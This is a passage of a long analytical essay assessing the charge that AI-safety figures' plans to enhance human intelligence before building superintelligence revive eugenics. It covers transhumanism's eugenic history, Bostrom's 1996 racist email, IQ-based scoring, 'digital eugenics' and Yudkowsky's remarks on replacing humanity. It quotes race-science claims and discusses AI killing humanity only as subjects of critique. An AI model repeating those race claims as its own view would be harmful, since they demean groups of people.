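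| A second wave of eugenics uses technology instead of breeding | Prepares the link between eugenics and AI | Direct: embryo selection for IQ is a standard example |
| Eugenicists developed transhumanism | Connects AGI to eugenics at one remove | Direct: enhancing humans is what transhumanists propose |
| Six other ideologies belong with transhumanism | Essential, since many people building AGI are not transhumanists | Mostly unnecessary |
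| Followers expect utopia or apocalypse | Explains why people accept the harms of the race | Partial: the fear of extinction carries over, and the plan does not need a utopia |
| The old prejudices survive | Explains why AI systems harm marginalised groups | Potentially serious, since somebody has to choose traits or people |
| Wealthy believers pay for the work | Essential | Relevant, but a different set of projects needs checking |
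| Nobody can test a system without a defined purpose | The main practical objection | None |

The connection is also personal, since Yudkowsky was an active extropian in the 1990s, before he founded the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) in 2000 and LessWrong in 2009. Critics made the argument about enhancement itself before most of the present plans existed. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* described Bostrom and his fellow transhumanists, under the heading "Eugenics to Guard Against Apocalypse", as wanting embryo selection and editing chiefly to produce more intelligent humans.

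The two-wave step of the argument depends on a very wide definition of eugenics. Torres said at the Truthdig event that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics, namely liberal eugenics. On that view, even an adult who consents to a brain implant is practising eugenics.

A wide definition of eugenics is harmless as long as nobody narrows it partway through the argument. Gebru and Torres need the wide definition to count enhancement as eugenics, but the word shocks people because of forced sterilisation and the Nazis. Someone can accept that a brain implant is eugenics in the wide sense without accepting that it resembles *Buck v. Bell*, so Gebru and Torres have to show the resemblance in the other steps of their argument.

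### Huxley and the first transhumanists

The historical claim linking transhumanism to eugenics is sound. In 1957 Julian Huxley wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and he called this belief transhumanism. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. One part of Globaia's guide wrongly states that he developed transhumanism during his presidency, but the error hardly matters because he had already been a eugenicist for decades. Torres adds that the rise of Nazism persuaded Huxley that eugenicists should reject racism, though he still supported eugenics.

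*Cosmos-Politanism*, by the historians of political thought Bell and Taillandier, offers even earlier evidence. It starts the history of transhumanism in 1920s Britain with J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal. Both men thought scientists would take control of human evolution, and recommended a mixture of eugenics and genetic engineering. Haldane expected people to raise humanity's intelligence by growing embryos outside the womb, using eggs and sperm from selected "superior" men and women. Bernal imagined humans who would spend their youth dancing and making love before surgeons fitted them with new senses.

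Haldane and Bernal were also socialists. They thought humanity had to abolish capitalism before it could transform itself, and Haldane criticised mainstream eugenicists for using outdated biology to make racial and class inequality look natural. This history supports the reply by James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. They objected in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" that the acronym lumps together people with incompatible politics and ignores a long left-wing tradition of hoping for radical technology. They made the same case two years later on a podcast, Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

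Hughes and Sennesh are right that transhumanism does not belong to libertarian billionaires. But this does not help much against the charge of eugenic descent, because the left-wing founders were eugenicists too. Haldane's reasons for planning who would be born were socialist, but he still wanted to prevent the birth of what he called the "inevitably inefficient one per cent".

According to Bell and Taillandier, between Haldane's time and the 1990s most transhumanists moved from socialism to liberalism, their centre moved from Britain to the United States, and they came to place their hopes in computing as well as genetics. Two habits of thought survived these changes. Transhumanists still expect more from re-engineering human biology than from better institutions, and they still give a small scientific or economic elite the job of working out what humanity needs. Bell and Taillandier call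 the second habit "vanguardism", a term that fits Yudkowsky and Soares's team of supergeniuses rather well.

### One creed or several

In a reply in Asterisk, Ozy Brennan disputes the claim that the seven ideologies form a bundle, but grants that Gebru and Torres have noticed something real. Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. They share these assumptions even though Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would strike a medieval peasant far more than their quarrels.

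Brennan argues that Torres wrongly infers the beliefs of everyone in a conversation from the assumptions behind it. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without accepting transhumanism or wanting to colonise space. Brennan also points out that cosmism and extropianism are nearly synonyms, so the bundle has fewer than seven separate members.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), who share many of Gebru and Torres's worries about AI, make a related criticism in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They compare definitions of AGI and find that these rest on conflicting values. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, for example, while the engineer Steve Wozniak proposed a machine that could walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. *Unsocial Intelligence* warns that sceptics about AGI, among whom it names Gebru and Torres, risk treating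 their target as more uniform than it is.

How much this matters depends on which version of the claim one tests. Torres does show that certain leading figures link the movements. Bostrom took part in the extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, helped found longtermism, and directed an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky's career is similar. But the careers of a few well-connected leaders do not show what thousands of readers and donors believe. Torres makes a more careful claim in the Truthdig article than the word "TESCREAList" suggests, writing that some effective altruists and longtermists do not hold the views the article condemns, and that the complaint is about what influential members express, promote or tolerate.

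Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, made a different case for unity. In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She compares the projects that longtermists now favour with those on extropian lists from the 1980s onwards, and finds the same superintelligent AI, space colonies and genetic and cognitive enhancement. In her account, transhumanists first justified these projects by promising marvels, and then learned to talk about safety and the survival of humanity. She cites a 2002 strategy paper in which Hughes advised them to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the technologies safe and fairly distributed.

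If both enthusiasm for a technology and warnings about it are evidence of the same hidden agenda, it is hard to say what would count against Gleiberman's reading. Hughes might have recommended safety and fair distribution because he believed in them, as his later defence of left-wing futurism suggests. Someone trying to advance AI would also be unlikely to demand the shutdown of every leading AI company.

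But the reading is stronger against the enhancement-first proposal than against AI safety work in general. Extropians wanted enhanced intelligence long before anyone presented it as a way to survive AI, so a critic can fairly ask whether the danger is a new justification for something they already wanted. That suspicion at least fits the order of events in Yudkowsky's case. It fits Benson-Tilsen less well, because he says he turned to enhancement after seven years of failing to solve alignment.

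### Bostrom's email and the "dysgenic" passage

The evidence that old prejudices survive begins with an email that Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, sent to the extropians' mailing list in 1996. He wrote that Black people "are more stupid than whites", and that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He explained that he was talking about average IQ and did not think it fair to treat Black people badly. Then he used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear the sentence. He argued that such bluntness, though he enjoyed it, was a poor way to persuade outsiders. Some people on the list objected.

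Bostrom learned that somebody had been searching the list's archive, and in January 2023 he published an apology before Torres could publish the email. He repudiated what he had written and called his use of the slur repulsive. He also wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". He said that whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability was outside his expertise and that he would leave the question to others.

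Torres infers that Bostrom still believes what he wrote in 1996. He may, but declining to answer is not the same as saying yes. His response was still poor from someone who had co-written a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence. He could have explained why his sentence was wrong without settling a scientific question.

Torres considers Bostrom's later work more important than the email. In a 2002 paper on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), Bostrom included a short entry on "dysgenic" pressures. He noted that in some places people with more intellectual achievement seemed to have fewer children, and that over a long period humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Torres points out that first-wave eugenicists used the same word and shared the worry, and suspects a racial meaning because white people at the time tended to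 have fewer children than other groups.

Bostrom listed this danger but largely dismissed it in the rest of the passage, which Torres does not quote. He wrote that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, that parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence and health, and that natural evolution was too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. He said nothing about race. A 2017 chapter by Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg has a real but indirect connection to race. It repeats that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated, and Torres found that one of the three old papers it cites compares the test scores and family sizes of white and nonwhite Americans.

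The part Torres left out is more relevant to human enhancement. Galton worried that the wrong people were having children and wanted the nation to pay the right people to have them. Bostrom shared that worry, but one of his reasons for not being alarmed was that parents would soon choose their children's genes. He left the choice to parents instead of the government but still treated the population's average intelligence as something to watch over, so a critic can quote the whole passage and still have a case.

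### IQ and the people who value it

Torres has plenty of evidence that effective altruists and rationalists admire intelligence. Torres quotes Zoe Cremer, a former effective altruist and now a critic of the movement, who writes that members introduce one another as intelligent and that surveys sometimes ask for their IQs. Cremer also described a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested, called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". In her account, candidates could earn points for IQ only if theirs was above 120, and would lose points for an IQ of 100.

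PELTIV is better evidence than most of the intellectual ancestry, because it is an example of selection by perceived worth in practice. "Instrumental" value means usefulness for some purpose, so a low score, like a low place on a scholarship committee's list, need not imply that a candidate matters less as a person. But members who wanted to keep usefulness separate from personal worth chose a poor name for the scheme.

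Other items in Torres's catalogue concern race more directly. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took figures about IQ and poverty from *The Bell Curve*, Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein's 1994 book, which suggested that genes may explain part of the gap in average test scores between Black and white Americans. According to Torres, Scott Alexander, who wrote the dialogue *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, said in a leaked email that "human biodiversity" was "probably partially correct". The term refers to the view that groups differ in traits like intelligence for genetic reasons. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, most of which Bostrom wrote, condemned the old eugenics for its coercion and its racist and class-based assumptions. Torres gives such statements little weight compared with the rest of the record.

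Few of these people wrote the plans to enhance humans before superintelligent AI arrives, so two other pieces of evidence matter more here. One is a passage in *What We Owe the Future* in which William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, suggests that cloning or genetically engineering researchers of Einstein's ability could keep technology advancing if the population shrank.

The other is Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to someone who asked how he would design a eugenics programme if he had to. He said the real first step would be to read the three best modern textbooks on animal breeding. He then described taxes and benefits based on how much each child would cost society and how much value it would produce over its lifetime. Parents who seemed likely to have a valuable child would receive a large cash bonus and free childcare.

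Torres acknowledges that this was a fictional exercise, not a serious proposal, but it is remarkably close to Galton's plan for subsidising promising couples. Yudkowsky was inventive about the economics, but nothing in the passage Torres quotes deals with what it would be like to grow up as a child whose parents had paid the tax. A thought experiment is not enough to show that he wants such a programme. It does suggest that a person can reinvent much of first-wave eugenics from economic reasoning alone, without noticing anything wrong.

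Torres also uses a weaker example. In 2019 Yudkowsky tweeted that falling IQ scores in Norway were alarming, but that the decline appeared within families and so could not be due to immigration or to less intelligent people having more children. Torres takes the tweet as a sign of how Yudkowsky thinks. Yudkowsky did consider a eugenic explanation, but he mentioned it to say that the data ruled it out.

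The dispute about IQ is also philosophical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" and "cruel" do. Whoever designs an intelligence test has to decide which kinds of behaviour are worth counting. If that is right, a plan to make people more intelligent always contains a judgement about which abilities are good, even when its authors think they are only relying on a measurement. Such a judgement can still be reasonable, since alignment researchers do need to be good at mathematics.

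### The money and the end of the world

Shared funders make up much of the evidence for the bundle's influence. Globaia's guide records that the billionaire investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million. Thiel, Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were all early backers of DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic.

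These payments are good evidence that people interested in the singularity and in effective altruism helped start the leading AI companies. They are weaker evidence about what keeps the race going, because Microsoft did not need to believe in a posthuman future to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI. Some of the links are also indirect. The guide lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

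A shared donor also doesn't prove a shared purpose. Gleiberman quotes the Singularity Institute telling donors in 2002 that hardly any charity could do as much good as bringing about superintelligent AI. The same organisation has since changed its name and now campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI. Torres writes in *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, that in this worldview humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. That describes some AI companies, but not Yudkowsky and Soares.

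Supporters of the enhancement-first proposal still fit the pattern of utopia and apocalypse in one respect, because almost any ethical problem with enhancement will look small to them compared with the death of everyone. Torres asks what a person would refuse to do if the goal were paradise, and Brennan answers that longtermists mostly treat such arguments as puzzles and do not act on them. The proposal's supporters can reach their uncomfortable conclusion without paradise or longtermism, since they expect AI to kill people who are alive now. The conclusion is correct if they are right about the danger, but if they have overestimated it, they will accept things they should have refused.

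Brennan hardly discusses eugenics in the essay. Brennan ends by accusing Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether, quoting earlier writings in which Torres proposed halting innovation and economic growth. That is a fair criticism of Torres's own programme, but a reader could accept it and still think that embryo selection for IQ continues Galton's work.

### The genetic fallacy

Suppose that every historical claim in the paper is true. Concluding from this alone that human enhancement is wrong would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a view by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. ("Genetic" here refers to genesis and has nothing to do with genes.)

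The history of eugenics supplies some examples. Galton developed the statistical idea of correlation partly to study heredity, and scientists with no interest in eugenics use it every day. Haldane helped found the mathematics of population genetics in the same decade that he recommended selective breeding. Benson-Tilsen borrows the "reversal test" from Bostrom, and its merit does not depend on Bostrom's 1996 email.

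Arguments from descent can also apply to the people who make them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the effective altruism forum, contends that Gebru and Torres's criticism of end-of-the-world thinking echoes a narrow set of theological and political debates from the early and mid-twentieth century. If questionable ancestry were enough to refute an idea, it could refute their criticism too. Torres now traces the TESCREAL movement to nineteenth-century Russian cosmism as well as to eugenics. Cosmism's founder, Nikolai Fedorov, wanted science to raise the dead, but that doesn't establish what is wrong with building AGI.

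The argument on the DAIR page is that because the goal has eugenic roots, many of the old prejudices remain widespread among those pursuing it and lead to harm today. This is a claim about causes, although Gebru can sound as if she is committing the fallacy when she calls the link to eugenics "direct". The history serves as evidence here, in the same way that heart disease in both of a patient's parents gives a doctor good reason to order tests but not to make a diagnosis.

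Others make a similar argument about society as a whole. Lazarus (2026), a psychiatrist at Temple University, writes that the habit of ranking human worth by biological or social fitness never fully disappeared and "simply evolved". In *Demography and the rise, apparent fall, and resurgence of eugenics*, Sear (2021) finds that eugenic ideology never entirely left universities and is now returning to mainstream academic discussion. On this reading, the danger is that people inherit an idea's assumptions along with the idea, and are no better than their predecessors at noticing them.

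### What the persistence argument has to show

A long list of offensive remarks cannot establish that eugenic attitudes persisted without a comparison to other groups. Torres said of racist and other discriminatory attitudes in the longtermist community that "once you start looking" for them, they appear everywhere. One would expect this if they were unusually common there, but also from any search through thirty years of emails, blogs and tweets by people who write constantly. Philosophers and mathematicians admired cleverness long before LessWrong existed, and American universities have selected students by test scores for generations. To show that the bundle inherited its interest in IQ from eugenics, critics would have to show that this interest is more common there than in comparable groups, or that people learned it from eugenic sources.

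Evidence that a community tolerates race science should also be weighed against evidence that it objects. Torres asked MacAskill in an online discussion why he had sought an endorsement from the podcaster Sam Harris, who had promoted Murray's ideas, and somebody deleted the question. But the Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned Bostrom's email in January 2023, and users of its forum still argue with Benson-Tilsen about eugenics. Critics would have a stronger case about enhancement if they showed that its supporters regularly leave such views unchallenged. Reports of race science at events on human enhancement are more relevant to this than a mailing list from 1996.

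The proposal must also depend on the inherited assumption, so that it would fail or look much worse if the assumption were removed. Racism is the least promising candidate on this test. The plan to produce cleverer alignment researchers doesn't depend on differences between races, and would be just as good or bad an idea if there were none. The plan doesn't obviously need a single scale of human worth either. Benson-Tilsen states his target as an IQ, but he rejects the idea that some traits are simply Good and wants parents to choose different things.

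The habits that Bell and Taillandier identify are better candidates. When Benson-Tilsen considers that enhanced people might build dangerous AI, his remedy is still more intelligence. Jaiswal opens her summary of the TESCREAL paper with the opposite view, that war, hunger and climate change do not persist simply because people lack intelligence, and that solving them requires collaboration and changes to whole systems. Benson-Tilsen's remedy resembles Haldane's hope of changing human character by selective breeding as quickly as politicians change institutions.

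Yudkowsky and Soares ask first for a ban, which is an institutional solution, and turn to biology only because they doubt that a ban can last. So, unlike many eugenicists, they have not ignored politics in favour of breeding. Critics have to answer their doubt by looking at how long treaties and monitoring regimes last.

Finally, a critic would have to show that the inherited assumption is likely to do harm in its new setting. Alignment may be a technical problem that a few exceptional people could solve, and relying on an elite would then be sensible even though it was disastrous in 1927. Haldane and Galton were also confident in relying on an elite, but they had little evidence that they could identify the right people. Today, that evidence would have to show how well anyone can predict which embryos or adults will turn out to be wise as well as clever, and whether those who choose them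 change their minds when a prediction fails.

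## Replacing humanity with posthumans: the charge of "digital eugenics"

In the October 2025 Truthdig essay, Torres argues that the harmful belief inherited from eugenics is that superior beings should replace inferior ones. Galton hoped the best families would outbreed the rest, and according to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares hope that posthumans will replace everyone. Posthumans are beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities far beyond any present human's.

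### The argument from replacement

The essay is a polemic, but it contains an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once somebody knows how to control it.
2. They hope it will lead to a future that belongs to posthumans, many of them digital.
3. They count these posthumans as part of "humanity".
4. So "humanity" in their sense could survive the end of *Homo sapiens*, and their warnings about extinction do not commit them to preserving our species.
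5. Replacing a species with a supposedly better one is eugenics at its most extreme.

The evidence for the first step is good. Torres quotes a footnote in a 2024 MIRI report that says it would be "tragic" never to build smarter-than-human systems. Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding this view, because their book says that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence. But they openly endorse "one day building new minds that surpass humanity" on the book's website, under *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* Torres also writes that they want superintelligence as quickly as possible. However, the same footnote says that people should build it only once they know how to do so safely, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that could take enhanced researchers decades.

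The third step depends on what "humanity" means. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), a paper in a bioethics journal, Torres collects some broad definitions. Bostrom once defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, an AI that killed everyone would count as humanity, so human extinction would not have happened. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must not happen while one of them is working to create our replacements.

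Torres quotes no such definition from Yudkowsky or Soares. They cannot be using Bostrom's, since they say an AI that killed everyone would cause human extinction. They may well be using one like Greaves and MacAskill's. Torres quotes them as saying that humanity should not "be replaced by something bleak", which does not rule out a replacement that isn't bleak.

### Two kinds of extinction

Torres distinguishes terminal from final extinction to explain what the broad definitions conceal. Terminal extinction happens if our species dies out, whether or not it leaves successors, and final extinction happens only if it leaves none. An epidemic that killed everyone next year would cause both. If the last *Homo sapiens* died of old age in a world full of posthumans, only terminal extinction would have happened. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction.

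That doesn't follow from the argument so far, because a person can be indifferent to the fate of a species as such and still care very much whether an AI kills eight billion living people. Torres's own paper allows for this by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls "equivalence views", only the process can be bad, because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On "further-loss views", the state is bad too, because of everything that will now never exist. "Pro-extinctionists" think the state would be better than our continued existence. Transhumanists hold a further-loss view if posthumans count as humanity, but Torres notes that some of them count as pro-extinctionists if "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*.

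Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. Torres would see nothing bad in the end of humanity if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered or died early as a result. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's complaint that the outcome is the same whether or not anyone can control superintelligence, because our species will die out either way. By Torres's usual standard, the two outcomes would be very different if an AI killed everyone in one and people gradually chose to become something else in the other.

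Torres could reply that the second transition would not be free, or that it would involve a great many deaths. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) makes the best argument for this. It defines "digital eugenics", a phrase Torres credits to the physicist Max Tegmark, as a form of transhumanism that gives up biology altogether. Digital eugenicists might upload their own minds to computers or build separate AIs to succeed us. Torres denies that an uploaded mind would be the person who uploaded it, because one copy could run in France and another in China, and a self cannot be in two places at once. If Torres is right, a population that unanimously chose to upload itself would be killing itself by mistake. The example shows that two copies can't both be the original person, but it doesn't settle whether a single copy could be.

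The definition also does not cover most of the enhancement-first proposal. Of the five methods its supporters have considered, only brain emulation would be digital eugenics, because the others leave people biological.

The last step of the argument, that replacement is extreme eugenics, also depends partly on how eugenics is defined. Digital minds have no genes, so creating them does not improve anyone's heredity. The comparison works if eugenics means ranking beings by their worth and making more of the better ones. But if posthumans took over by force, "eugenics" would be too mild a term.

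### What Yudkowsky said in the interviews

Torres relies heavily on three conversations in which Yudkowsky took part without Soares. Torres attributes the same view to both men, but these conversations are evidence only of Yudkowsky's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram for more than four hours on the MLST podcast, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). Yudkowsky said that he was not worried about "being replaced by a better organism", but was worried that the organism would not be better. The remark probably comes from an early part of the episode on "Species Succession" or the next part, on consciousness and the preservation of value.

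More shockingly, Yudkowsky said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were "the only way, and a reliable way" to create godlike superintelligences who cared about each other, were aware of the world and were having fun. He added that people don't actually face this trade-off. Torres includes that caveat in the October essay but not in the earlier article on digital eugenics. The essay also describes Yudkowsky as making the trade "happily", which is Torres's word.

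Yudkowsky was talking to Daniel Faggella, who thinks the great moral aim of AI research should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. The remark probably comes from Faggella's interview *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Its announced subject was human augmentation as a safer path to AGI, so Yudkowsky seems to have made the remark while discussing the enhancement-first proposal.

Yudkowsky was answering a hypothetical question, not proposing a plan, and he has spent years trying to prevent the deaths he was asked to imagine. His answer is still startling, because he would accept the killing of every living person, without asking them, for the sake of beings who do not yet exist. Someone who holds that view and is mistaken about what is "reliable" could do terrible things, so his denial that we face this trade-off is less comforting than it would be from someone who would refuse to make it.

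Yudkowsky and Soares seem not to have answered Torres's essay directly. The closest thing to a reply is on the If Anyone Builds It website. Just after endorsing minds that surpass humanity, they say that killing everyone who gets in the way of one's vision sounds like "supervillain behavior". They doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious, and they expect one built in a rush to leave the galaxies empty of anything worthwhile. The supervillain remark is hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky told Faggella, unless he thinks killing for a vision is permissible in an imaginary situation but not in any that is likely to arise.

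The two statements agree about what makes a successor better. Yudkowsky would consider an AI worse than humans, however intelligent it was, if it felt nothing and cared for nobody. That separates him from people who would welcome almost any advanced AI as the next step in evolution. Torres's article on digital eugenics lists him with several of them, including Google's co-founder Larry Page and the philosopher Derek Shiller. Shiller argues that people should arrange their own extinction once the planet's resources could support better lives for artificial creatures. On LessWrong, *The Memetics of AI Successionism* treats such views as ideologies that spread because they relieve the discomfort of thinking about AI's dangers.

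The third conversation took place in early 2023, after Yudkowsky had appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. According to the *Transcript*, one of the hosts asked him at the end to imagine that humans were coexisting with superintelligent AI in 100 years, and explain how that had happened. Yudkowsky disliked the word "coexistence". He predicted that somebody would have solved alignment and, in a sentence Torres does not quote, said that if humans were alive at all, the superintelligences were "being quite nice to them".

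Yudkowsky then wondered whether it would be ethical to have human children if people could have transhuman ones. He saw the case for letting an existing person choose eternal youth without any "brain upgrades". But he compared deliberately having an ordinary child, when this could be avoided, to deliberately having "a very crippled child". Torres's version of the passage omits Yudkowsky's remark, three comments later, that he has friends who strongly disagree with him about this.

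Yudkowsky then described a happy future of "beings of light" living in a network of computers powered by the Sun. Perhaps, he said, people would be sentimental enough to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep the planet as a park. Torres takes this to mean that posthumans would eliminate us. Yudkowsky seems more likely to mean moving everyone into the computers and preserving the Earth instead of using it for materials, since he suggested maintaining the Sun so that the park could last. He did not say what would happen to people who wanted to stay.

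Torres also reports Yudkowsky as saying that everyone in AI safety has always been fighting for this future. He did say something close to that about people who had been involved for a long time, but then corrected himself, saying it was maybe not literally everyone but "the whole old crew".

### What the plan needs

Torres's argument runs together changes that differ in who makes the decision and in who is left at the end.

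The smallest is modest enhancement, in which some people become cleverer and everyone else goes on as before. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that their researchers would need only enough intelligence to work out how to build a truly aligned AI. They would not have to become superintelligences with minds millions of times larger. Benson-Tilsen's target, an IQ of about 205, is not modest by most people's standards, but a person that clever would still belong to our species.

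A larger change would happen if people chose to alter themselves or their children over many generations until their descendants were posthuman. In *Human Genetic Enhancements*, Bostrom writes that transhumanists hope "we" shall eventually become posthuman, and that some look after their health or arrange to have their bodies frozen so that they can take part. They want to become posthumans, not to be eliminated by them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines a peaceful version in which humans and AIs live together for a while, some of them merge, and the AIs and cyborgs leave to settle the galaxy. The remaining humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to real relationships. If they die out, the story ends in terminal extinction, although nobody has killed anyone.

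Torres most fears displacement, in which people who decline to change lose their place in the world anyway. Torres predicts that posthumans would come to see our species as a useless relic that wastes resources. The essay offers little evidence for this beyond Yudkowsky's remarks, but at least one philosopher, Shiller, already reasons this way.

The enhancement-first proposal needs only modest enhancement. Someone could support it while hoping that humans stay much as they are for a million years, and want cleverer researchers only as insurance in case a ban on superintelligence fails. Torres's charge would not apply to that person's version of the plan.

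But Yudkowsky and Soares also want the enhanced team to prepare the way for superintelligence. That gives a reader who dislikes the posthuman future a reason to distrust their version of the plan, even if no step in it harms anyone. The team would be preparing a change that most people alive have not asked for.

Torres has another objection to the plan, which does not depend on posthumans. If nobody can control a superintelligence for long, enhanced researchers cannot learn how to do it either. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a self-modifying AI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison assumes what it needs to prove, because Torres cites no law about AI comparable to the physical laws that rule out perpetual motion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that alignment is possible in principle, but that isn't a proof either. If alignment is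 impossible, cleverer researchers might be the ones to find out, provided they were willing to report that the project that created them could not achieve its purpose.

### The remark about children

Yudkowsky's comment about "crippled" children is better evidence about attitudes to the unenhanced than the one about sacrificing humanity, because it describes a future he hopes for, while the other concerns an imaginary dilemma.

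It does not reveal a wish to harm ordinary people. He was willing to let living adults refuse the upgrades, and he expected superintelligences to treat humans well. Unlike Galton, he was not ranking some living people above others, and he included himself when he asked whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways".

But he did treat the ordinary human condition as a defect that parents should avoid passing on once they can. The idea seems to be an old one for him. In a December 2005 lecture, later published as Yudkowsky (2006), he pointed out that the designer of an AI has more power over it than a parent limited by genes has over a child. He asked what it is ethical to build if it is not ethical to build a human, and concluded that humans have a duty to do better by their children than "we were done by". The children he meant were AIs, but by 2023 he was applying a similar standard to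 human parents.

Once only some people are enhanced, a judgement about the whole species also becomes a judgement about particular people, such as an unenhanced child in a class with enhanced ones. Disability scholars have debated for decades the larger question of what preferring a trait implies about people who lack it, and Yudkowsky made that question harder for himself by choosing disability as his comparison.

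The remark fits badly with how other proponents defend enhancement. Liberal eugenicists and Benson-Tilsen leave the choice of traits to parents, who might choose to have a child much like themselves. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be ethical, though he did not propose to forbid it. If every parent came to agree with him, no more ordinary humans would be born, even if nobody displaced the existing ones. The last ordinary humans would be the adults who had asked only for eternal youth.

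## Coercion and choice: the main defence of voluntary enhancement

If every parent freely came to share Yudkowsky's view of ordinary children, nobody would have forced anyone to do anything. Many proponents of enhancement think this separates them from the eugenicists. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What made eugenics wrong was that it used force.
2. Present proposals for enhancement do not use force.
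3. So present proposals lack what made eugenics wrong.

The economist David Friedman gives a simple version of this defence in *Eugenics and Libertarianism*. He uses an example from the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who imagined couples choosing which of their possible children to have, so that a child would not have to inherit the mother's short sight or the father's bad heart. Friedman calls this libertarian because parents decide only about their own children and impose nothing on others.

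Even if both premises are true, they show only that voluntary enhancement lacks the fault that made eugenics wrong, and it could still have other faults.

### Agar's liberal eugenics

The philosopher Nicholas Agar developed this defence in his 1998 essay "Liberal Eugenics". He wrote that the old eugenicists wanted to produce citizens who fit a single pattern. Under liberal eugenics, the state stays neutral about what a good life is, and parents choose improvements for their children according to their own values.

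Agar starts by comparing genetic enhancement with upbringing. Parents are already allowed to use special diets and tutors to make a child stronger or cleverer. Genes and environment work together to produce such traits, so he sees no moral reason to treat genetic improvements differently. He also doubts that the line between curing a disease and improving a healthy person matters much, since people once regarded homosexuality and left-handedness as diseases.

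But he would not let parents do whatever they like. He worries that if they all follow the dominant values of their society, the new eugenics will become like the old. His remedy depends on distinguishing capacities, such as intelligence or strength, from life plans, such as becoming a painter. Genetic engineers may learn to improve a capacity, but they will never be able to predict a life plan, because five minutes of a medical drama might inspire a child to become a doctor. Parents who design a child for one plan therefore risk limiting the child's other possible lives.

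Agar therefore adapts the political philosopher John Rawls's rule that an unequal distribution is just only if it helps everyone, especially the worst off. Agar applies the rule to the possible lives of a single child, so an enhancement is acceptable only if it improves the child's prospects under every life plan, especially the plans that would otherwise go worst. Resistance to influenza probably passes this test, while extra height for basketball probably fails. Greater intelligence passes if intelligence is one general ability that helps with everything. Agar would be more cautious if the psychologist Howard Gardner is right that people have several intelligences, some of which interfere with each other.

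So Agar requires more than the absence of force. He would also restrict parents' choices for the sake of the child, and he expects some liberals to complain. His test would rule out genes that made a child brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at friendship, even if the parents hoped for an alignment researcher.

### Genomic liberty and its exceptions

Benson-Tilsen's version is a public policy proposal that gives parents more freedom. In *The principle of genomic liberty*, he asserts that parents have a right to choose the genomes of their children, and that the state should not interfere. He compares this to freedom of speech, which people can defend without approving of everything people say. In one of the best-known cases, he thinks deaf parents should have the legal right to make their child deaf, although he is undecided about whether doing so is moral. Agar also believes in free choice,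 but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would not let them do this, because he thinks hearing is useful in so many kinds of life.

Benson-Tilsen gives five kinds of choice extra protection. Parents could refuse to intervene at all, pass on their own traits, or make a child more typical. They could also make well-informed choices aimed at the wellbeing of the child or of others. He also lists six kinds of choice that a state could restrict without violating the principle.

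| What a state could restrict | Benson-Tilsen's example | Whom the restriction mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly unsafe choices | A man who would grow ten feet tall and die of it | The child |
| Removing a core part of human nature | Taking away empathy, conscience or self-awareness | Human dignity |
| Choices that do extreme harm to others | A child so disagreeable and unconscientious that psychopathy is likely | Other citizens |
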